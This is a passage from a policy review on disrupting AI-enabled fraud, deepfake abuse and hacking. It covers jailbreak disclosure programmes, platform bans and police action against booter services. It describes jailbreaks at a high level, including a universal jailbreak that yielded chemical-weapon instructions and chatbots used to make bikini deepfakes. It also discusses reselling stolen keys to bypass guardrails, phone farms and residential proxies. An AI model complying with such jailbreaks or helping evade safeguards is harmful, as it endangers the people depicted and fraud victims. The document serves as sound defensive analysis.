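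Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most developers make private reporting too difficult. They found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both required researchers to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

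Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate outlet may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

Confidentiality gives developers time to fix a flaw, but it can also hide a slow or inadequate fix from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, alert every affected company and allow publication after a limited period, as a US centre has done for software flaws since 1988. They have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, but the software precedent shows the idea can work. Evaluators can also set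 their own rules. Transluce, a group that tests AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of the most severe jailbreaks, but remains free to publish its other findings.

### What developers pass on

An offender banned by one company can open an account with another, and a jailbreak for one model may work on a rival's. Companies can limit both by sharing information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

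Developers can also help others interrupt steps that never involve a model. A chat log may contain details of a bank account or website that the police or a bank could act on. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate. It has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

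Developers have an established route for reporting child abuse material, through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images. Matching is good at recognising known images but can't recognise newly generated ones, so Anthropic uses a classifier for new material. The classifier accounted for 2,018 of the reports.

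All this requires developers to examine conversations that users may have thought were private. A mistake about a user also does more damage once the developer shares it outside the company, because the user may then have to clear their name with several organisations.

### The dispute over open weights

None of these later measures works on a model that people have downloaded, and opponents of open weights point out that publication can't be undone. If offenders find a serious use for a model a year after its release, they will still have the model.

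Supporters reply that independence from the developer also protects legitimate users. When Hughes and colleagues used a language model to sort forum posts, they chose an open-weight one so that sensitive data never left their machines. Fable 5 was withdrawn overnight, but nobody can do that to a downloaded model. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model's internal workings, and small companies can adapt it without depending on a rival. Security testers can use it for authorised work that hosted models refuse.

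Supporters also argue that one more open model adds little risk if offenders can already get something similar. Anthropic's own tests partly support this. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models generally published with open weights, could find the flaws in the Amazon report and write the same demonstration as Fable 5. But the argument applies only to abilities that are already widespread, so it would not justify publishing a model with the hacking skill of Mythos 5.

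The evidence of actual misuse is strongest for sexual images. Users have adapted open-weight image generators into tens of thousands of models that depict specific real people, and dark-web abuse groups tell members to avoid hosted services. The evidence for hacking is weaker up to mid-2026. Forum members mostly found offline models inferior, and the serious attacks in Anthropic's report used the company's own hosted models. But that report can't show how many attackers used open-weight models, because Anthropic sees only its own users.

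Keeping a model hosted is no guarantee of safety either, as the Grok episode showed, though xAI could at least restrict it afterwards.

Guardrails on hosted models may slow hackers less as open-weight models improve. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models capable of cyber work would soon be widely available, some with open weights. Forum members would then lose less quality by running a model offline instead of using a hosted one. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should therefore test a version with its refusals trained out, since offenders can make that version themselves.

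## What platforms and hosting services can interrupt

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't stop them misusing it, but they still depend on other companies' forums to learn techniques, servers to download files and apps to reach victims. Offenders teach each other on some platforms, such as hacking forums and Telegram groups, and carry out the offence on others, such as dating apps and online marketplaces. X served both purposes during the Grok episode, because users copied requests from one another and published the images in the same threads.

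Removing a tutorial from a forum affects only people who haven't yet learned the technique, while a dating app that closes fraudulent accounts affects everyone who uses the technique there, wherever they learned it.

### Who can act at each step

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technologies behind faked sexual images into 11 categories. Many have counterparts in fraud, so a similar map works for both offences:

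| Step | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a technique | Forums, chat apps, sites that host guides | Remove posts, close communities |
| Finding a tool | Search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Demote results, refuse adverts, remove apps |
| Getting and running it | Model-sharing sites, web hosts, sign-in services | Delete files, end the service |
| Paying for it | Card companies, payment apps | Refuse the seller's business |
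| Carrying out the offence | Social networks, dating apps, marketplaces | Check accounts, limit messages, remove content |
| Replacing closed accounts | Phone companies, device makers | Restrict bulk sales of numbers, remove apps that disguise traffic |

A few large companies provide services at several of these steps. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided the sign-in button for 53. They also cite an early 2026 count that found 55 nudifying apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though that figure doesn't measure how many people used them to undress someone in an image. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

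App stores can also pressure developers. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

Payment firms have the most influence over sellers who need ordinary customers. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked six of them, including Visa and PayPal, to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools. But some sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, and a community that sells nothing may not need payments. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2016, with no visible effect on its activity.

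Civitai, a site where users share image-generation models, banned models of real people in spring 2025. Users then uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted almost 35,000 such models, so about one in seven reappeared there. Others may have moved to private collections or file-sharing services. Hugging Face also forbids sexual material made without consent, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on reports and on moderating a very large site.

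Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in talk of models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban had displaced users there. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with activity before the ban. One 4chan user's complaint is more informative. He wrote that people now had to make new celebrity models privately, and that he couldn't find models for two of the women he wanted. The ban had made his search harder but hadn't stopped him.

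The same researchers studied six Reddit communities for AI-generated sexual images, where 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a nudifying app. Two-thirds included a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could end rewards and delete credits. Mentions of it fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other apps. Reddit could have blocked referral links itself. None of the ten most prolific promoters had been banned from any community they posted in.

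### r/deepfakes

In December 2017, journalists found a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Within weeks, fans had set up a Reddit community called r/deepfakes, where they shared videos and tips. Reddit closed it on 7 February 2018.

VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) puts the subreddit's membership at nearly 90,000, while The Week's *Deepfakes* gives the BBC's figure of more than 91,000. The community was growing quickly, so the outlets may have checked at different times.

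On the day it banned r/deepfakes, Reddit split one rule into two, covering involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors, and closed communities devoted to either. Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had banned pornographic deepfakes in the previous week. Some members had expected r/deepfakes to survive because other sites, not Reddit, hosted the videos. Reddit also closed older communities that shared fakes made with Photoshop, but left up r/SFWdeepfakes and other offshoots that didn't allow pornography.

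Members had started looking for other places to gather before the ban. Some went to Discord channels or set up their own websites, and many moved to MrDeepFakes, which opened about a week after the ban. They could publish and commission videos there and get technical help. By the time the site closed in 2025, it had more than 650,000 users.

Reddit therefore removed the technique from its own site without stopping its spread. The removal may still have slowed the spread, because the subreddit had gained its 90,000 subscribers in about two months, on a site where millions of people could come across it by accident. Nobody can know how large it would have become by 2025 if it had stayed up.

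### r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where members shared ways to get around chatbots' guardrails. In one thread, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone replied with a deepfake. WIRED reported the exchange in *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*.

The ban came before WIRED published its article, although accounts of the ban can give the impression that the article caused it. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported the ban on 18 December, and the WIRED article describes the community as already closed. WIRED's enquiries could still have prompted the ban, because the magazine had contacted Reddit while preparing the article.

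Reddit gave different reasons because it took two separate actions. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that Reddit's safety team removed the request and the deepfake after WIRED alerted it, and that a spokesperson cited the rule against non-consensual intimate media. In its notice on the closed community, Reddit cited Rule 8, "don't break the site", which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Reddit hasn't explained how the members broke that rule. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that their prompts threatened Reddit's data deals with AI companies, but offers no evidence.

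The banned community had about 229,000 members and apparently received no warning. Many members moved to Discord, and some put their prompts on decentralised platforms, where no single owner can delete them. Nobody has measured how many people stopped looking for jailbreaks, so the ban's effect on misuse is unknown.

### What studies of closures found

Researchers have studied other closures in more detail, but most of the communities involved existed to harass people or spread extreme views rather than to teach a technique.

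| Community | Comparison | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Its own earlier activity | About four months | Posts, active users and visits roughly halved |
| r/The_Donald, 2020 | The subreddit's earlier activity with its replacement site's | 120 days | Daily posts down 55%, active users down 65% |
| r/Incels, 2017 | The subreddit's earlier activity with its replacement site's | 120 days | Daily posts down 73% |
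| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Deepfake sections of three other sites with the sites' other sections | 23 weeks | Activity rose in several deepfake sections |

Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum Kiwi Farms from cyberattacks on 3 September 2022, after a public campaign. Other suppliers also dropped the forum, and it went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compared the forum's activity and web traffic before and after Cloudflare's decision, and also examined its Telegram channels and its main rival, Lolcow Farm. Members moved to Telegram while the forum was down but soon came back, and there was no significant shift to Lolcow Farm.

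Vu and colleagues also report that 87 per cent of casual users left, while about half of the core members stayed. These figures probably exaggerate the effect because they include everyone who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, so someone who lost interest in 2016 counts as having left in 2022. The fall in daily activity is a better measure, but activity returned to its old level at one point after the study.

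The publicity also attracted people. Web traffic briefly doubled after Cloudflare's announcement, and the study counted 1,488 newcomers, whose posts were unusually abusive for the first few weeks.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied two communities whose leaders organised a move from Reddit to a new website. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before Reddit acted and another to activity afterwards, then measured the drop between them. For r/Incels, the drop in newcomers was about 150 per cent of the earlier daily average. The drop could exceed 100 per cent because the community had been growing fast, so by the time of the ban the first line was well above that average.

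Those who moved posted more per person than the old membership had, mainly because the most active members were the most likely to move. The researchers matched usernames across the two sites and found that the typical person from r/The_Donald posted about 43 per cent less after moving. The r/The_Donald group became more hostile toward its usual targets, while the r/Incels group showed no clear change.

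Many members stay on a platform after it bans their community. In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities at once. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6 per cent of the affected users left Reddit, and those who stayed became 4.1 per cent less toxic on average. About 5 per cent became much more toxic. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) reports that after an earlier ban, in 2015, members set up replacement communities, which Reddit quickly closed.

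These results suggest that closing a community makes it smaller and slows recruitment, at least for a few months. They apply less well to know-how, because a tutorial works just as well with few readers, while a harassment forum depends on having many members.

### After MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, blaming data loss and the withdrawal of a "critical service provider". *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is the most relevant study because it concerns a community that taught people to make deepfakes, and because it has a comparison group. It used other pornographic sections of the same sites to estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new US law.

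The deepfake section of one site that the study does not name had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of a second site had 103 more posts a week, and a 4chan request board had 3,294 more. In a random sample of the board's threads, 86 per cent opened with a request for a sexual deepfake.

The researchers conclude that activity mostly moved elsewhere, but displacement probably explains only part of the rise. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The increase on the first site alone was more than five times that, and it began in mid-March, well before the closure. Better image generators could have caused much of the growth, and comparing with the other sections wouldn't have controlled for this, because those sections contained mostly ordinary pornography.

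The 4chan result is weaker still. An outage took all of 4chan down for 11 days in April, just before the new law passed. The researchers also had only nine usable comparison boards, so even the most extreme possible result would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck. The study is good evidence that losing MrDeepFakes, the largest site, didn't stop the supply of deepfakes, but it can't show how much larger the supply would have been if the site had stayed open.

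### Making accounts more expensive

Platforms where offenders look for victims can act even when a technique is widely known. They can ask new users to verify a phone number, limit how many strangers a new account can contact, and look for signs that one person is running many accounts. Hughes and colleagues point out that defenders have often searched for repeated text, which works less well when AI can word every message differently. Signs that don't depend on wording, such as the device or phone number behind an account, therefore matter more.

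The effect depends on what an account costs and how much it earns before the platform closes it. For a scam that relies on many accounts:

profit per account = people contacted × share who pay × average payment − cost of the account

As an invented example, suppose each scam account reaches 50 people, one person in 5,000 pays, and the average payment is $400. Each account then brings in $4 on average. If an account costs $1, the scammer makes $3. If better checks raise the cost to $5, the scammer loses $1 per account. The platform could also make $1 accounts unprofitable by closing them after ten contacts, when each has brought in an average of 80 cents.

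Suppose a forum removes the tutorial instead, and a newcomer spends ten hours finding another. If that time is worth $200, it adds only 20 cents per account for someone who goes on to use 1,000 accounts, and the scam is still profitable. For someone who plans to use ten, it adds $20 per account, and the scam isn't worth starting. Removing tutorials therefore mainly deters small-scale beginners, while the total cost of accounts rises with the size of the operation. In the earlier romance-fraud example, too, stricter account checks cancelled out the benefit of a better model.

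The cost of accounts does much less to stop sexual image abuse, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one account and probably already has it. Removing the tool or the image is likely to achieve more.

### Phone farms and residential proxies

Offenders have responded by making their accounts look like those of ordinary people. One method is the phone farm, a collection of real phones that software controls together. *Скам как стартап по подписке* ("Scam as a subscription start-up") (Antipov, 2026) describes fraudsters assembling farms from equipment sold on online marketplaces, or renting a ready-made cloud version for $3,000 a month. If a rented farm keeps 1,000 accounts open, each costs $3 a month. If a platform closes 700 of them, the remaining 300 cost $10 each.

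*Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Human Security warned in July that AI was dramatically lowering the barriers to entry for operators of the farms. If so, AI will offset some of the extra cost that platforms impose on them.

Offenders also need believable internet addresses, since a platform will notice hundreds of "users" connecting from one data centre. A residential proxy sends their traffic through someone else's home connection. Gold (2026), in *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat*, lists malware, free VPN apps and games with hidden proxy software as common sources of these connections. Corrons and Rubín (2026), in *Your IP, Their Traffic*, explain that some people agree to share their connection for a small payment without realising what strangers may do with it. Parr (2026), in *How Static ISP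 Proxies Make Fraud Harder to Detect*, warns that static proxies, which keep the same address over time, make a fraudulent account look like a settled household.

Platforms can do better by examining the software making requests than by blocking IP addresses one at a time, which may also block a family whose connection the offender used. *The PaperPhone Cluster* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, describes a bot network that pretended to be mobile phones and used 75,000 addresses in 43 countries over two weeks. CrowdSec linked the addresses this way. It believes the bots were copying web pages, not committing fraud, but the same approach could expose linked scam accounts.

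Device makers can reduce the supply of proxies. Gold reports that LG moved to ban proxy apps from its smart televisions after researchers found that more than 42 per cent of its apps could covertly turn a set into a proxy.

The growth of this trade suggests that account checks hinder offenders, since few would pay $3,000 a month to get past checks that didn't work. But the companies describing the threat often sell protection against it, and people also use phone farms and proxies for advertising fraud and copying websites. None of these reports measures how much fraud the checks prevent.

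### Objections to closing communities

Critics of closures argue that members will move to closed channels and become harder to stop. Medeiros and colleagues saw this on 4chan, where long-standing members directed others to Session, an encrypted messaging app that requires no identifying details. One thought the law didn't cover images shared there. But private groups have difficulty recruiting unless newcomers can find them through a public site. The Session groups relied on links in 4chan threads. According to one user, moderators left these links up for hours even though they were banned. Removing them quickly would make the groups harder for beginners to find, even if experienced members stayed.

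Researchers and police also lose track of a community when it moves. Medeiros and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025 because the group had moved to a board whose archive was much harder to copy. Platforms can limit this loss by preserving public posts before a forum closes and giving vetted researchers access to them. Leaving a forum open for study harms the people in the images, but it is easier to justify when investigators are using what they see to identify offenders.

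Some people object to infrastructure companies making these decisions at all. Cloudflare at first refused to drop Kiwi Farms, arguing that a court should decide, but changed its mind when it judged that the threat to people's lives was growing faster than the police could act. Its decision also knocked a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand offline, because the group used the same host. A company that protects or hosts a site usually has to keep or drop all of it, whereas a forum can delete a single thread. It therefore makes more sense for infrastructure companies to act against a site devoted to abuse than against a general forum with some abusive members.

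Closures can also harm legitimate work on security and safety. People who test chatbots learn from published jailbreaks, and developers can fix the ones they see. Around the time Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, X was changing its terms to forbid jailbreaking, effective 15 January 2026. Researchers could lose their accounts under such a rule for the kind of jailbreaking that other companies invite them to report.

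Platforms can reduce this harm with narrower rules. In 2018, Reddit banned sexual deepfakes but left communities for other face-swapping open. It could have told the moderators of r/ChatGPTJailbreak to send serious jailbreaks to the developers and remove requests to undress real people, and closed the community only if the moderators refused.

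## What law enforcement and legislators can interrupt

A platform can close an account, but it can't search the owner's home, arrest a seller or make it a crime to possess a tool. Police, courts and legislators can, and they can act at several steps:

| Step | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a tool | Warn people who search for one | Many who see the warning would never have offended |
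| Learning from others | Infiltrate or seize a forum, arrest well-connected members | Members regroup, and copies of guides survive |
| Building a tool | Arrest the maker, seize the website | The site can return under a new name |
| Reselling access | Let the developer sue | Defendants may live abroad |
| Getting paid | Freeze funds, press payment firms | Cryptocurrency, and offences without payment |
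| Keeping a tool or guide | Make possession an offence | Researchers need some of the same material |

The best measurements of the effects of such actions come from an older trade, the sale of denial-of-service attacks. These attacks knock a website or home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Websites called booters sell them by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who need hardly any technical skill. Many of these customers are teenagers who want to throw an opponent out of an online game. Police have acted against booters for about a decade, and researchers have counted the attacks before and after police acted.

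### What happened to the number of attacks

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) was the first detailed evaluation. It recorded many of the attacks with decoy computers that resemble the badly configured machines booters exploit. It also used the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of attack records to study two later waves of seizures.

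The last column below multiplies the size of each fall by its length. For example, a 30 per cent fall lasting ten weeks avoids three ordinary weeks' worth of attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
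| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains and arrest seven people, December 2022 | 13–43%, depending on the records | About 6 weeks at most | 0.8–2.6 |
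| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | – |

By this measure, the most effective event involved no seizure. The owner of Hack Forums closed a section of the site after a phone call with an FBI agent, and customers lost the place where they compared booters and found new ones. Some of the effect may have come from the arrests of vDOS's two alleged operators seven weeks earlier.

Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from court cases. Attacks fell after the Mirai sentencing, but the fall differed greatly between countries, and other events around that time may have disrupted the market. Taking down one large booter had a short effect, while taking down many at once had a longer one.

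### Separating an effect from Christmas and from displacement

Attacks rise and fall with school holidays, and for much of this period they were also growing. Both teams therefore used interrupted time-series models, as Luu and Samuel did for ChatGPT's release, but added a term for the time of year:

log(expected attacks in a week) = starting level + long-term trend + time of year + effect of the intervention

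The last term applies only while the effect lasts. For December 2018 it is −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.68, there were roughly 32 per cent fewer attacks than expected from the trend and the season.

Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks were well below their model's prediction, then matched those periods to events. About a dozen publicised events fell within the three years they modelled, so a drop could have coincided with one by chance. Differences between countries make chance a less likely explanation. After the Webstresser arrests, for example, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not clearly in Russia, where offenders had less reason to fear extradition.

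Christmas is a bigger problem for the 2022 seizures. Converting the published coefficients into percentages allows a comparison with the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown:

| Attack records | Christmas 2021, no takedown | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | −37%† | −39%† | +27% |
| AmpPot decoys | +24% | −43%† | −33% |
| Alerts from the security company Netscout | −18%† | −16%† | +3% |
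| Booters' own totals | −9% | −13%† | 0% |

(† = statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a change less than one time in 20. The Netscout figures cover only the type of attack most associated with booters.)

In two of the four records, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021 as they did after the seizures a year later. The records cover only two Christmases, so the model has little data for estimating a normal one. Vu and colleagues accept that the 2022 fall may reflect both the seizures and the season. The other two records suggest that the seizures reduced attacks, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. For the Cambridge decoys alone, the plausible range is 3 to 62 per cent.

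The researchers looked for displacement by checking whether surviving booters got busier. After December 2018, one surviving booter ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. After December 2022, the largest survivors stayed about the same size, and new small booters made up the loss. Displacement can also involve a change of method. From March 2019, the booters' own totals kept growing while the decoys recorded little growth, probably because booters were moving to a kind of attack that the decoys couldn't detect.

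Woollacott (2026) reports in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* that enforcement has had some effect on the number of attacks, but that hijacked cloud servers and very large networks of infected devices have made them more intense. A count of attacks alone would miss this increase in severity.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

A booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks, has to be online for every attack its customers launch. A criminal chatbot that passes requests to someone else's model also has to be online whenever its customers use it, so seizing its website should interrupt them in much the same way. Seizing a site that offers a model for download wouldn't interrupt people who already have a copy, because they no longer need the site.

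AI misuse is also harder to count than denial-of-service attacks, which leave a record on the decoys. Researchers can't reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote a phishing email. If police seized several criminal chatbots, researchers could measure visits to the replacements much more easily than any change in fraud.

The booters that returned after December 2022 had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, but attacks recovered within about six weeks, so counting visits alone would be misleading.

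### Warning people early

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used Google adverts to warn people in the UK who searched for booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK had been rising, but Collier and colleagues found that they levelled off during the campaign. The slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth resumed a few months after the adverts stopped. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

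This was one campaign in one country, and the results of later campaigns were less encouraging. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries, using six similar countries without adverts for comparison. Under their method, difference-in-differences, if attacks fall by 150 a week in a country with adverts and by 100 in the comparison countries, the adverts get credit only for the extra 50. The results were mixed, and the researchers concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term.

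Their method could easily miss a modest effect. In one booter's records, 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country, so if adverts had stopped a tenth of the Dutch attackers, attacks on the Netherlands would have fallen by only about 5 per cent. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early over an alleged breach of its advertising rules.

Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked because many young customers believed booters were legal, or nearly so. If they are right, warnings are more likely to deter a teenager searching for an app to make fake nudes of a classmate than a romance scammer, who already knows fraud is a crime.

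Police now send far more warnings. In April 2026, forces from 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to people they had identified as booter customers, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many recipients stopped using booters.

### When a newcomer's first post is harmless

Police could also warn people when they join a criminal forum. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, provide some evidence on whom these warnings would reach. They took a leaked database from the forum nulled.io, covering January 2015 to May 2016, and used a language model to label the opening posts of about 121,000 threads as benign, grey or crime-related. For example, a request for feedback on a Photoshop picture was benign, while a request for help with a program for secretly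 controlling someone else's computer was crime-related. Grey posts might or might not have had a criminal purpose.

Of the roughly 33,000 users who started at least one thread, over two-thirds began with a harmless or ambiguous one. Those who moved towards crime usually did so gradually, from harmless to ambiguous threads and from ambiguous to crime-related ones.

This seems to leave time for an early warning, but most of the people warned would not go on to post about crime. Of all thread-starters, 37.5 per cent wrote at least one crime-related thread. If 30 per cent began with one, then another 7.5 per cent moved on to one later, which is about one in nine of the remaining 70 per cent. A warning that accused everyone in that group of offending would be wrong, or at least premature, about the other eight in nine. A general notice about the law would do less harm, and so would a warning sent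 only when someone registers with a criminal service.

"Newcomer" is also imprecise. Hoheisel and colleagues labelled each user's first thread, which may not have been the user's first activity. About 89 per cent of active users never started a thread, and nearly half of all comments were replies to crime-related threads. Someone whose first thread was about films might already have asked for a stolen password in a comment. The language model agreed with human labels in 83 per cent of a 100-post test, and the data predate ChatGPT. The study is more useful as evidence against treating forum membership as guilt than for deciding when to send a warning.

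### Infiltrating and seizing forums

Police can run a criminal site themselves. When police closed the dark-web market AlphaBay in 2017, many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring it. Before the December 2022 seizures, the NCA set up fake booters, which it used to warn displaced customers after they registered.

The fake sites received 7,001 visits in two months and were mostly inactive about a week after their peak. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that their wider aim was to make customers distrust every booter. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on Hack Forums than five years earlier, and less belief that booters were legal, though few posts discussed this. A fake criminal chatbot might work at least as well, since Dupont and colleagues found forum members who already suspected that such services were traps.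 Police would have to make sure that it never gave anyone a working tool or tempted people into an offence they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

Seizing a forum has a more visible effect, but it often doesn't last. After police took down RaidForums, a forum for stolen data, in 2022, BreachForums quickly replaced it. Europol later saw the same pattern when police acted against BreachForums. Members keep their copies of guides and know each other's usernames, so they can rebuild the discussion elsewhere.

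Seizing a market can do more damage than seizing a discussion forum, because stolen data can be made useless after it has been sold, while a tutorial stays useful to people who have read it. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, Genesis Market had been selling about 1.5 million stolen digital identities when police seized it in 2023, and buyers used them to take over accounts and commit bank fraud. Victims can change stolen passwords, so a seizure can make the market's stock useless even if the sellers open another shop.

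A seizure can also give the police a forum's database. The leaked nulled.io database contained about 400,000 private messages as well as the public posts. Such records can help investigators find suppliers and customers long after the forum has closed. Counting the remaining posts would not measure this benefit.

### Should police target bridgers?

Sundriyal and colleagues propose that police focus on bridgers, the 8.8 per cent of Dread accounts that wrote nearly half of all the content. If hackers, forgers and launderers depend on a few intermediaries, arresting them should do more damage than arresting the same number of ordinary members.

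How much police can slow the spread of techniques by removing intermediaries depends on how many there are. Suppose 20 intermediaries connect two communities, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing on a new technique in a given month. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Removing ten of them lowers it only to 65 per cent, and removing 18 lowers it to 19 per cent. On Dread, about 3,000 accounts connected the earlier stages of fraud with the later ones, so techniques could probably still spread through many others if police removed some. Targeting particular intermediaries would work better if a few of them introduced most new techniques, but the published figures don't establish that.

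A bridger may also have committed no offence. The term covers anyone who posts widely enough, including a journalist, a security analyst or someone who mainly likes to argue. Hoheisel and colleagues found that about 63 per cent of nulled.io's thread-starters never opened a crime-related thread. Some may have committed crimes without mentioning them, but police need evidence of a crime, and a large number of posts isn't enough.

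One person may also have several accounts, and several people may share one. Finding the person behind a Dread account is likely to be difficult because everyone reaches the forum through Tor. Booter customers were much easier to trace because only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, and none came through Tor.

Other members may also take over a missing bridger's role, much as new booters replaced those seized in 2022. The bridger's old guides may stay online.

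Nobody has tested what happens when police remove bridgers. Researchers could delete the bridgers from a copy of the archive and see which communities lose contact, but that assumes the remaining members don't adapt. A better test would compare communities that lost their bridger after an arrest with similar ones whose bridgers stayed. If new techniques took longer to spread between the communities that lost one, the case for targeting bridgers would be much stronger. Until then, bridgers are more useful to watch than to arrest, because their posts may give banks early notice of a new method.

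### Arresting toolmakers

Arresting the person who runs a tool can cut off all its customers at once. After the December 2022 seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never returned. One operator wrote that this kind of income was risky and unsustainable, and another looked for ordinary programming work. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours.

In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, typically within two days. The first wave of seizures had apparently removed the less committed operators, and those who remained had learned to prepare. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) describes another booter that survived losing a domain in 2022. When authorities seized it in September 2026, it reportedly had more than 550,000 users.

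The makers of criminal chatbots probably vary in the same way. WormGPT's creator quit because of publicity alone. Early action may therefore remove many hobbyists with little effort, while the remaining sellers need longer investigations. It is still unclear whether arrests make the effects of a seizure last longer, because the largest police operations against booter services combined the two.

### Suing resellers: Storm-2139

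Companies can sometimes act before the police do. In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of Storm-2139, the group that used stolen access keys to get past the guardrails on Microsoft's OpenAI service and resold that access. A federal court in Virginia let the company seize a website central to the operation.

In a February 2025 account of the case, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. After the seizure, some members of the group blamed each other, and several sent Microsoft information about other members. Others published personal details about the company's lawyers.

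The lawsuit therefore disrupted the group's website and its members' trust in each other. But this is the plaintiff's account, and it gives no figures for how many customers lost access or found another seller. A civil court can't send anyone to prison, and a defendant in Iran may ignore its judgment. The approach suits a large company whose own service the resellers have abused, but a woman whose face appears in one of their images would have much more trouble paying for an international lawsuit.

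### Following the money

Losing a convenient way to pay can drive customers away from booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the customers who had used PayPal at one booter, vDOS, switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators. Cutting off payment methods can thus reduce the number of casual customers without closing the business.

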